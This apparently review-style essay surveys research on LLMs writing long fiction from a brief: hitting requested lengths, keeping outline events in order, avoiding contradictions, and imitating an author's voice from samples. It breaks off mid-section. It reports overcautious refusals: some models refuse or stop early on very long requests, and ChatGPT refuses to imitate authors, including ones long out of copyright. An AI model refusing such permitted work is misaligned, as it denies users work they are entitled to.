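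Models also misjudge how much they have written. *LIFEBench* asked models to add a word count to each text, and they tended to overestimate the length of long texts that fell short of the requested length. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the request, whatever the real length was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted a text in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it, but this helped only with requests for short texts. A model that overestimates its word count may stop too early, though the study did not test whether correcting the count would make it write more.

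Some models increasingly refused or stopped early when asked for more than 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they did so in more than 10% of cases on average. A base model also refused, so training models to be cautious assistants can't be the only reason.

### Newer models

Models have become much better at reaching a requested total length since 2024. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ConStory-Bench, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, while GPT-5 averaged 9,050 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 still fell short, averaging 5,584 and 2,765 words respectively.

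*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 180 prompts derived from published short stories. The table shows the length of the models' stories as a percentage of the length requested.

| Model | Requests for 1,000–4,000 words | Requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 139% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111% | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119% | 57% |
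| Gemini 3 Flash | 112% | 37% |

At these rates, a request for 12,000 words would produce about 11,300 from GPT-5.4, 13,100 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 6,800 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the second column is based on only 30 prompts. The overshoot in the first column matters more to someone who drafts one section per request, because twelve requests for 1,000 words each could produce a story of nearly 17,000 words.

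Quality scores can hide a shortfall in length. The LLM judge in this test wasn't told how long each story was meant to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7 on the shorter requests and 57.1 on the longest ones, even though its longest stories were too short. GPT-5.4, which wrote nearly the full length, dropped from 76.9 to 59.5. Writing less may partly protect a model's score, since a shorter story has fewer places to go wrong.

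Some of the newest models are more likely to write too much. *MA-Bench* (October 2026), a test of planning documents, set a limit of 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never reached the limit, although it averaged 7,084 without one. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 and reached the limit in 27 of 30 documents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 and reached it every time. More reasoning also led to longer documents. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1,584 words at its low reasoning setting and 2,321 at high.

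The provider's content filter cut off 9 of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 documents, and the model's shortest output was 101 words. When a story breaks off in the middle, the length instructions may therefore not be the cause.

None of these newer tests counts sections, so they can't show how often a current model would skip section 7. The best indirect evidence is from Goldstein and colleagues' document-drafting test, where GPT-5.5 followed nearly all the rules for single sections. A model that regularly left out sections would struggle to do that, but the documents weren't fiction, so the result may not apply to creative briefs.

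## Keeping the outline's events in place and in order

A story can have all twelve sections at 1,000 words each and still not tell the story in the outline. Section 9 of the sample brief contains five events. A lawyer hands Pruitt a report with her signature on it, she knows she never signed it, she sees the green paint on the back page, she understands that Wendell forged her name, and she says nothing. Suppose a model opens the section like this:

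> The lawyer slid the report across the table and asked if that was her name at the bottom. Pruitt looked at it for some time. It was a better signature than hers, with a proper loop on the D. She had signed nothing last spring except a card for a man in Drainage, who then decided not to retire. She squared the report with the edge of the table.

If no one turns the report over before the section ends, the scene leaves out the paint and Wendell. It still reads well, and a script that counts headings and words would pass it.

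An event can also happen earlier than the outline places it. Suppose Wendell signs a birthday card in Pruitt's handwriting in section 6 to make the family laugh. Some clients would consider that a good clue. But if Pruitt looks at the card and works out that he has been signing her reports, there is nothing left to reveal at the hearing, even if section 9 follows its own outline entry exactly.

Section 10 might repeat an event by having Pruitt sit in her car, turn the report over and realise with a shock that Wendell forged her name, which she had already realised an hour before. Section 11 might introduce a contradiction by having her remember telling the lawyer that the signature was a fake. A judge that compares section 9 with its entry will find neither fault, because section 9 itself is fine.

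A model can also depart from the entry by giving Pruitt a line of dialogue where the outline calls for silence. Models tend to resolve conflicts too directly, which makes this mistake more likely.

### Scoring the order of events

A simple way to score order is to take the share of event pairs that the story tells in the outline's order. Twelve sections with one main event each give $12\times 11/2=66$ pairs. If Pruitt works out the forgery at the start of section 6, that event moves ahead of three others, so the story scores 63 out of 66, or 95%. A story that swaps two minor neighbouring events scores 98%. The first change ruins the ending and the second is harmless, but their scores are close because the measure depends only on the order of events, not on what the reader learns from them.

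The order of telling also differs from the order in which events happen. Wendell forged the signature months before the hearing, but in the outline the reader learns of it in section 9. A story that reveals the forgery in section 6 therefore departs from the outline, even if its chronology is consistent.

Yes-or-no questions work better for this. A judge can answer four about each event: does it happen in its own section, does the reader learn of it earlier, does a later section present it as new, and does a later section contradict it? That makes 20 questions for section 9 alone, and the judge needs the whole story to answer most of them. This workload is probably one reason many tests measure something simpler.

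### Repeated and missing points in 2020

Well before models could write long stories, they had trouble using each point of an outline exactly once. In *PLOTMACHINES*, Rashkin, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) trained models to write from outlines made of short phrases that a program had extracted from existing texts. The phrases were in no particular order, so the experiment could test how often a model used each one, but not whether it kept events in sequence.

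For 50 plot summaries of films, books and TV shows, the researchers counted the paragraphs that mentioned each outline point. The human-written summaries mentioned a point in about one paragraph on average. GROVER, a model with 345 million parameters, mentioned each point in about twice as many paragraphs, while an older model called Fusion tended to leave some points out.

Length probably explains part of the difference. GROVER's texts were about two and a half times as long as the human ones, and Fusion's were little more than half as long. But the original GPT wrote even more than GROVER and still tended to omit points. GROVER also often finished its story partway through and started another, which would lead it to repeat points.

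In a small comparison of complete stories, human raters thought GROVER used the outline more than the researchers' own model, PlotMachines, but they preferred PlotMachines for narrative flow and ordering. A judge that rewards outline use may therefore reward repetition.

PlotMachines wrote one paragraph at a time and kept a separate memory of the outline and the story so far. After each paragraph, it updated every column $M_j$ of that memory:

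$$M_j^{\text{new}}=(1-g_j)\odot M_j^{\text{old}}+g_j\odot \hat{M}_j$$

Here $\hat{M}_j$ is the proposed new content, which the model computes from the old memory and the latest paragraph. The gate $g_j$ contains values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content to overwrite, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. On stories from Reddit, adding the memory to the GPT-2 version raised its word overlap with the human stories from 26.6 to 31.1 on a standard 100-point measure.

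A standard current model has no separate record of this kind, so it has to infer from the outline and the text in its context window which events it has already used.

### From plan to prose

Zierstek and colleagues measured how well their book-writing model followed its plans. The results show where a model can depart from a plan while turning it into finished prose. The model has 14 billion parameters and wrote the plans itself, so they aren't evidence of how well a frontier model follows a user's outline.

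The test used 360 requests with a median length of 74 words. From each one, the model wrote a short preview of the book, then a book plan, then the first chapter. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how well each stage carried over the one before it, then converted the ratings to percentages.

| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
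| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

On this scale, a mark of 1 becomes 0% and a mark of 7 becomes 100%. A score of 50% therefore corresponds to a mark of 4, and doesn't mean that half the events are missing.

The high scores for the preview aren't surprising, since most of a 74-word request fits easily into a blurb of about 100 words. The 39.2% for the first chapter is probably not as bad as it looks, because a book plan covers the whole book and a good first chapter wouldn't carry out most of it.

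Comparing each chapter with its own plan is more useful. Chapter 1 scored 73.1%, chapter 2 scored 65.4% and the last chapter evaluated scored 50.8%, or marks of about 5.4, 4.9 and 4.0. The decline was uneven, and the lowest chapter average was 37.2%. Zierstek and colleagues consider this level of plan-following too low for reliable book-length writing.

They attribute part of the gap between chapters 1 and 2 to the order of the work. The model plans chapter 1 directly from the book plan and writes it before planning the rest. That could explain why later chapter plans stray from the book plan, but not directly why a chapter strays from its own plan. As the story grows, its text may also weaken the plan's influence on the next sentence. Very long outputs eventually fell into repetition that the model couldn't escape, which may have lowered some later scores.

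### Attention to a plan the model doesn't follow

Zierstek and colleagues found that the model kept attending to its plan as the book grew, which suggests that a loss of attention to the plan does not explain the decline. While writing a chapter, the model typically gave about half of its attention to that chapter and half to earlier material. On average across 128 generated books, later stages still drew on the request, the book plan and the chapter plans. In one example from a later chapter, attention to the planning material remained strong even though the model could also draw on finished chapters.

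The model therefore kept attending to the plan even as its chapters followed it less closely. Zierstek and colleagues take the attention result as evidence that the plan remains a stable source of information. It may be, but that is of little use if the model doesn't follow the plan.

Attention weights show which parts of the text feed into the next token, but not what information the model uses from them. While writing section 9, a model could attend heavily to the outline entry and use only the lawyer and the hearing. Averaging the weights can also obscure the few moments that matter, since the smear of paint needs only one sentence in a thousand words. The later-chapter example is also a single case, and "earlier material" at that point includes finished prose as well as plans.

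The model in this study departed from its plan even though it had a fresh one for each chapter. If frontier models do the same, checking each section against its outline entry may help more than reminding them of the outline. Checking is easier when a writer drafts in stages.

### Revealing too much too early

In the same study, Zierstek and colleagues tested whether a first chapter leaves important questions open, which gives some evidence about whether frontier models reveal things too early. The language model Gemma 4 31B extracted features such as unresolved questions from the text, and fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed.

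Only 7.2% of GPT-5.5's chapters and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.8's passed, compared with 15.9% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 32% of those from the researchers' own model. The test is strict, and its designers also built the highest-scoring model, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the low scores are consistent with the description of a default voice that explains too much.

The requests in this test were short and mostly left the model to decide when to reveal things. An outline that puts the discovery in section 9 gives much clearer guidance, and a frontier model may well follow it. But the outline also creates a new risk, because a model writing section 3 already has the sentence about Wendell forging the signature in its prompt. Earlier experiments with banned words found that mentioning a word can make a model more likely to use it. Including a secret in an outline might similarly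 make a model more likely to reveal it early, though nobody has shown that it does.

A writer could add "Pruitt doesn't yet connect the paint with Wendell" to the entry for section 3. This makes the timing explicit but mentions the secret once more.

### Contradictions between sections

The best data on contradictions comes from the ConStory-Bench prompts that Li and colleagues published in March 2026. Their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looked for these kinds:

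| Category | Examples of subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | conflicting dates, effects without causes, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | forgotten experiences, knowledge a character couldn't have |
| World-building and setting | broken rules of the world, places that move |
| Facts and details | changes of appearance, names or numbers |
| Narrative and style | shifts of perspective, tone or style |

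Some of these also catch failures to follow an outline. If section 3 omits the green paint but section 9 still mentions it, the smear is an effect without a cause. If section 3 includes the paint and section 9 forgets it, the paint is an abandoned plot element. But if both sections omit it, there is no inconsistency for the judge to flag.

In one of the four types of prompt, the model had to expand a fairly complete plot, such as one about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery and runs into a bull moose. This type is the closest to writing from an outline, though the plot is a paragraph and not a list of sections. The table compares contradictions per 10,000 words for these prompts and for open-ended ones that gave only a minimal setup.

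| Model | All prompts | Minimal setup | Plot supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Grok-4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 2.02 |

Most models contradicted themselves less when they had a plot to work from, but GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3.1 contradicted themselves more. The results with and without a plot come from different stories, and the researchers chose the type of prompt to suit each story, so the plot may not have caused the difference. Most of these models made errors of fact and detail most often. GPT-4o most often made timeline and plot errors, although its stories were very short.

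These rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how many contradictions a reader would find. At GPT-5's rate, only about one 12,000-word story in seven would contain any. In Wan and Chen's test, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna was about 60 times GPT-5's. A later model is unlikely to be that much worse, and Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which probably counted many things that o4-mini missed or accepted.

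Li and colleagues tested their judge on 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found an average of about 14% according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. They finished all 200 stories in two days and earned a dollar per story, so the result shows little about what a careful editor would find.

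### How far apart the contradictions are

For each contradiction, Li and colleagues measured the distance between where the story established a fact and where it contradicted that fact, as a percentage of the story's length. The last column gives this distance in words for a story as long as the sample brief's.

| Type of contradiction | Average distance | In a 12,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 3,720 words |
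| Dates and times | 29.7% | 3,560 words |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 3,050 words |
| Numbers | 23.8% | 2,860 words |
| Rules of the world | 23.4% | 2,810 words |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,800 words |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% | 560 words |

The paper concludes that errors of time and geography call for better long-range memory, but the distances alone are weak support for that. Two points chosen at random in a story are on average a third of its length apart, so a gap of 30% is about what we would expect if contradictions had nothing to do with distance. The perspective errors are unusual because they occur so close to the text they contradict. A slip from "she" to "I", for example, usually contradicts a nearby sentence.

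The gaps also differ much more in words than in percentages, because some models write longer stories. For dates and times, GPT-4o's average gap of 39% is about 490 words in a typical story, while GPT-5's 48% is about 4,300 words. GPT-5's average could easily change with another set of prompts, because it is based on only about 40 timeline errors across nearly 2,000 stories.

In Li and colleagues' averages, five of the seven types of contradiction fall before the 40% point of a story, although they describe contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60%. For the bridge story, the averages would put a typical contradiction in section 5 or earlier, so an editor who checks only the second half would probably miss many of them. The paint detail has to stay consistent from section 3 to section 9, a gap of half the story, which is longer than any average distance in the table.

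The researchers also looked for a warning sign of contradictions. In two Qwen3 models, contradictory passages had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the models were less certain about the next token. Li and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions whenever uncertainty rises. But contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are correct. A comparison with correct passages containing the same kinds of detail would be more convincing.

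### Frontier models with an outline they didn't write

None of these experiments tests the sample brief directly by giving a frontier model somebody else's outline and checking that every event is present and in order. Wan and Chen's models wrote from a fixed chapter outline, but a machine wrote the outline and the judge never checked the stories against it. GPT-5.5's high score on rules for single sections in the document-drafting test is more encouraging, but business documents rarely need to withhold a fact from the reader for six sections.

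*LongEval* (2025) scored older models on how well their long texts, such as research papers, matched the required content. Writing in one pass, GPT-4o scored 82 out of 100 for content but 21 for length. It apparently covered most of the required points in a text that was far too short, much as a model might summarise a hearing from an outline in one paragraph.

*LongEval* provides a reference point for the 82 by randomly replacing parts of texts and scoring them again. The content score was 88 with no replacement, 85 when each part had a 10% chance of replacement, 80 at 20% and 52 at 90%. GPT-4o's 82 therefore falls between the scores for 10% and 20%. In section 9, a loss of that size could mean leaving out the lawyer's opening question or the smear of green paint.

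## Learning a voice from sample texts

The sample brief ends with three passages by one author and no instructions for using them. Suppose the one about the school canteen begins like this:

> The canteen had run out of forks on Tuesday, and Mrs Abbott, who had ordered four hundred spoons in the spring on the strength of a discount, walked up and down between the tables telling the children that most of the world ate peas this way. Nobody asked which part.

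A model writing the bridge story has to separate the author's manner from the subject of the samples, then apply that manner to a cracked bearing. The peas and spoons in this passage are part of its subject. The author's manner shows in how a very short sentence follows a long one, and in how the narrator never says whether the discount was a good idea. The passage doesn't mark this difference, but the other two samples help, because a habit that appears in all three, in a canteen, at a funeral and in a driving test, probably belongs to the author.

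One way to fail is to keep too much of the sample:

> The depot had run out of salt on Tuesday. Pruitt, who had ordered four hundred traffic cones in the spring because they were discounted, drove out to Harlan Creek in the sleet, and nobody asked why.

The opposite mistake is to keep only what is easy to see:

> Pruitt's flashlight shook as it moved along the bearing, over the rust and the ice and the long dark crack that somebody had tried so hard to hide. The paint was green. It was a secret, and secrets had a way of coming out.

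The sentence lengths are about right here, but the narrator explains what the paint means, which the author of the samples would never do. A better attempt might be:

> Whoever painted over the crack had used green paint, which the county did not own. They had painted the bolts as well, and had gone around the county's inspection tag with what must have been a smaller brush.

People make the second mistake too. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them as well, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

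*HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system given several samples may blend them into a bland average or follow whichever one stands out most. In the sample brief, the funeral passage would probably stand out most because it has five similes.

### Imitating ordinary people

A model asked to write like Hemingway can draw on all the text by and about him in its training data, so a good imitation shows little about what it learned from the samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues avoided this problem in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) by having models imitate 400 people who wrote news articles, work emails, Reddit posts or blogs.

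For each test, GPT-4.1 summarized a real text by one of these people. The model being tested then received the summary and five other texts by the same person, and had to write a new text with the summarized content in that person's style. The six models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Wang and colleagues measured the results in four ways. An authorship-attribution program ranked all the authors in the genre by how likely they were to have written the imitation, which passed if the imitated author ranked in the top five. An authorship-verification program compared the imitation with the real text that had been summarized, to test whether the same person had written both. A third measure compared features such as word categories and syntax with each author's usual profile. The AI detector GPTZero classified each text as written by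 a human or a machine.

The table shows attribution results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better models, with GPTZero's verdicts in the last column.

| Genre | Real texts, author in top five | Imitations without samples | Imitations with five samples | Imitations with samples that passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
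| Reddit posts | 89.7% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 18.7% |

Guessing would put the right author in the top five in 10% of cases for news, 3% for emails and 5% for the other two genres.

The samples contributed little to the apparent success on news. Without any samples, the program still identified the right journalist 88% of the time, probably because journalists cover different topics and the summary revealed the topic. In the other genres, samples roughly doubled the success rate but left it well below the rate for real texts.

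Verification has the same weakness. The program accepted 94% of Gemini's news articles and 86% of its emails when the model was given no samples. With samples, the rates rose to 97% and 96%, higher than the program's accuracy on real texts (about 89% in both genres). The figures aren't quite comparable, because the one for real texts presumably includes pairs by different people. But a program that accepts most texts written without samples of the author's writing isn't measuring voice. Blogs are a better test, and samples raised their acceptance rate only from 10% to 21%.

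Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a style in structured genres but struggle with informal ones. Their results support the claim about informal genres better than the claim about structured ones.

The measure based on style features gave a different result for blogs. In a follow-up with three of the models, 83% of the imitations were closer to the right blogger's profile than to anyone else's, about the same as for the bloggers' real posts (82%). Yet the attribution program matched only 44% of those imitations to the right blogger. The models apparently reproduced the features that researchers know how to count but missed others that the program had learned to recognise.

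GPTZero classified almost none of GPT-4o's news articles, Reddit posts and blogs as human-written. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is particularly good at detecting OpenAI's models, so the differences between models in this column may not mean much.

### Which samples to include

The follow-up also tested four ways of choosing samples. The first was to vary their number, and going from two samples to ten made very little difference on any measure.

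Imitations were worse when the samples were on the same topic as the new text. The right author ranked in the top five for 36% of emails, down from 69%, and for 17% of Reddit posts, down from 35%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of a writer's range. This is plausible, because a model can't separate style from subject when neither varies. But the measure based on style features hardly changed, so something else may have caused part of the drop. The result is mildly reassuring for the bridge story, since none of its samples involves bridges.

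Matching the length of the samples to that of the new text raised the share of Reddit imitations that passed as human from 11% to 52%, but fewer imitations matched the author's feature profile.

The last option was to give the model the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, and let it continue. More imitations then passed as human in every genre, with the share for blogs rising from 9% to 22%. Attribution didn't reliably improve, and it got worse for emails, so a human opening may make a model sound more human without making it sound more like the particular writer.

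Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found that the consistency of an author's samples was the best predictor of a good imitation. How distinctive the author was didn't reliably matter. Together with the result on topics, this suggests choosing samples on different subjects, written in a consistent style. For example, a client who wants at most one simile per section would do better to replace the funeral sample if it uses more than that.

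### Newer models

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were available in January 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2. The models had to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style. One prompt gave minimal instructions, and another also specified which features of style to mimic.

To score the results, they used a program called LUAR, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same person. The cosine distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is:

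$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as a success if it came within 0.265 of the reviewer's own text, the cut-off that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

Most of the models did badly. Their reviews mostly clustered apart from those of the people they were imitating, and a classifier could be trained to tell which model had written a text. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people reuse their own.

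Copying reduces the distance because copied sentences are in the author's style, so any score based on similarity to the samples needs a separate check for overlap. A client can check roughly by searching the finished story for strings of five or six words from the samples. That search would catch "on the strength of a discount" in the first failed attempt above.

Shin and colleagues tested a harder version of the task, in which a model had to rewrite single sentences in another person's style after seeing only a handful of that person's sentences. They measured how far each rewrite moved away from the original writer's style and how far it moved towards the target's, with a maximum score of 1 for each. On Reddit posts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 for moving away but only 0.12 for moving towards, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.81 and 0.08. On blogs, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo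 for moving towards the target's style (0.09 against 0.13). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, came closer to the target's style than GPT-5.4 in all three genres.

GPT-5.4 clearly dropped the original style but didn't adopt the target's. It probably used its own default voice instead. The researchers' own small, specially trained system did only slightly better on Reddit, at 0.15, so a few sentences may be too little to work from.

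Zeng and Nini's experiment is also evidence of a default voice, though it tested only GPT-4o. The model rewrote emails, text messages and tweets to sound like a particular person, using four kinds of prompt. One kind had it first write a checklist of that person's writing habits. For the tweets, it had about 2,000 tokens of the person's writing, close to the length of the bridge story's samples. No prompt produced imitations that reliably passed the established authorship verification programs, and some programs rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected real texts by other people. This was partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than a person's.

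### Imitating novelists, with human judges

All of these tests used programs to judge style, and none involved fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people judge literary prose. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US graduate programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Cormac McCarthy and Ottessa Moshfegh. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task.

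The writers and the models worked from the same prompts. Each contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style by PhD students in English, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. For Moshfegh, they had to write 250 words in which a narrator keeps rewatching footage of the September 11 attacks. This is the closest the research comes to a creative brief with samples, although the passages were at most 450 words long.

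The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the original excerpts, much as Zierstek and colleagues later did with whole books.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In separate tasks, readers judged which passage in each pair was closer to the author's style and which was better written. For the style task, they also saw the author's original passage.

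The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the reported ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they were. The paper describes the experts' odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 for prompted models as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but they correspond to choosing the human passage two to three times as often as the AI one. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, with the figures for prompted models converted from the odds ratios.

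| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports figures that look more extreme, with experts preferring human writing in 82.7% of cases under prompting. The experiment is the same one, with the same writers, authors, models and numbers of pairs, except for a different group of general readers (131 people instead of 516). The percentage is higher because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. If each expert independently preferred the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority would prefer it about 83% of the time.

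The paper also gives the readers' reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax. Experts also agreed with each other much more than general readers did, so the 51% for style may partly reflect people who weren't sure what to look for.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the model's default voice. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts liked prompted passages less when Pangram rated them as more likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

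The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is indirect, because readers never compared a prompted passage with a fine-tuned one. The prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. The fine-tuned results also rest on 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones. But a shift from 29% to 74% is too large for these differences to explain easily, and 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models beat the human writers on style.

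Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author, including the cost of generating 100,000 words. But the method requires an author with books to train on, so three samples of 600 words wouldn't be enough.

### Training with a style score

Fine-tuning on an author's books teaches a model to reproduce particular passages. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write its own stories and rewards it for sounding like the author.

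They first trained a judge to score how similar two passages are in style. Real passages from different books by one author counted as fully similar, and passages by different authors as not similar at all. To get examples in between, they had another model rewrite between 10% and 90% of the sentences in real passages. They then used the judge to train a story writer with 8 billion parameters. For each plot, the model wrote 16 versions, and training made it more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average. The total reward was:

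$$r=0.6\,r_{\text{style}}+0.3\,r_{\text{content}}+0.1\,r_{\text{completeness}}$$

A separate language model graded the content, and the completeness score was based on the length and the closing line. The stories were meant to be 1,200 to 1,500 words, a little longer than one section of the bridge story.

The table compares the trained models, one for each author, with GPT-oss-120B, the best of the untrained models. GPT-oss-120B had no sample passages in its prompt for these results.

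| Author | Trained 8B model | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Mark Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

These scores seem suspiciously high. A pair of passages scores 1 if it is as similar as the top quarter of real pairs by the same author, so three-quarters of real pairs score less than 1. An average of 0.98 would make the imitations more similar to Austen's writing than her own passages usually are to each other. This may be partly because the judge compared each story with the book the model had trained on, while the real pairs came from different books. But the same judge provided the training reward, so the model may have learned to get high scores without learning Austen's voice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may still depend partly on vocabulary and subject.

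No human readers evaluated these stories. The models also missed features that a reader would notice at once, such as Hardy's dialect and the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities*. The method is promising mainly because it can train a model on stories with any plot, but the scores don't mean much without a judge independent of the reward.

### Refusals to imitate named authors

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing to write in the style of famous authors. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, Ars Technica found that it was refusing for dead authors too, including Hemingway and Dickens. The fullest account is The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026).

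ChatGPT's refusals to imitate famous authors are fairly soft. In *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, Engadget asked for Agatha Christie's style. ChatGPT said her works were still under copyright, then offered a mystery with the qualities she is known for. Engadget considers this closer to a disclaimer than a real refusal. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Copyright win* that a request for Steinbeck's style produced an unprompted 750-word story about the Depression, built on his "broader qualities".

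It isn't clear which authors ChatGPT refuses to imitate. The Next Web suggests that the refusals now cover any author still in copyright, which fits Christie but not Dickens, who died in 1870. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, got a refusal for Stephen King but none for Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe. As of December 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models contained nothing about imitating authors in text, so the behaviour may vary between requests.

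Among other companies' chatbots in the audit, Gemini imitated living authors without comment, Claude and Copilot did so with caveats, and Perplexity refused. The reports attribute these differences to policy and legal risk, not ability.

Every example in these reports names an author, and none of the reports tests samples supplied by the user. The brief for the bridge story names no author, so ChatGPT can't refuse it over a name, although a model could still recognise a famous passage. Hajdari suggests that describing a style without naming the author may still work, and leaving the name off the samples is an equally simple precaution. The reports are several months old and predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

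### Why samples in a prompt fall short

The poor results could mean that a prompt can't convey a voice. They could also mean that researchers used too few samples, or models that are now out of date.

The models' age probably doesn't fully explain the result. Gupta and Ishihara and Shin and colleagues tested much newer models than GPT-4o, and those still mostly failed. But those tests gave the models very little to imitate and didn't involve fiction. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 20 excerpts and expert readers on a model like Claude Fable 5.2, and the 29% could well be higher now.

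A few more samples probably wouldn't help much either. Ten samples were hardly better than two for everyday authors, and 20 excerpts with a written description didn't satisfy the experts. The human writers did better with the same 20 excerpts, so the prompt apparently gave a skilled person enough to work from. Those writers chose which authors to imitate and may have already known the books, but the models had probably read many of the same books in training.

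Prompting with far more samples might work better. Fine-tuning used about 583 times as many tokens as prompting, so the experiment varied the amount of text as well as the method. A context window of a million tokens can hold around ten novels, but none of these studies filled one with an author's work. Fine-tuned models trained on more text did no better than those trained on less, which suggests that changing the weights mattered more than the amount of text. But even the smallest training set was far larger than 20 excerpts.

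The best explanation for now is that the models' default voice interferes with imitation. Prompted models seem to pick up a good deal from the samples, as the bloggers' feature profiles show, but they add their own clichés and unusually varied vocabulary. Fine-tuning removes those habits, which prompting can only counteract sentence by sentence. If this is right, samples should work best for voices already close to the default and worst for voices like that of the bridge story's narrator, who leaves things unexplained.

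How much this matters depends on the reader. General readers found the prompted passages as close to the author's style as the human passages, and slightly better written. An editor who knows the author's earlier stories would judge more like the experts, and would probably notice the difference by the second paragraph.

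## Keeping the voice through a long text

Most of the imitation tests asked for a few hundred words at a time, less than one section of the bridge story. A model can get the voice right for that long and still lose it later. Section 1 might begin like this:

> In nineteen years Pruitt had failed eleven bridges, and the county, which could not afford to repair them, had repainted the signs giving the weight limit. The signs were very clear.

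Section 11 of the same story might contain this:

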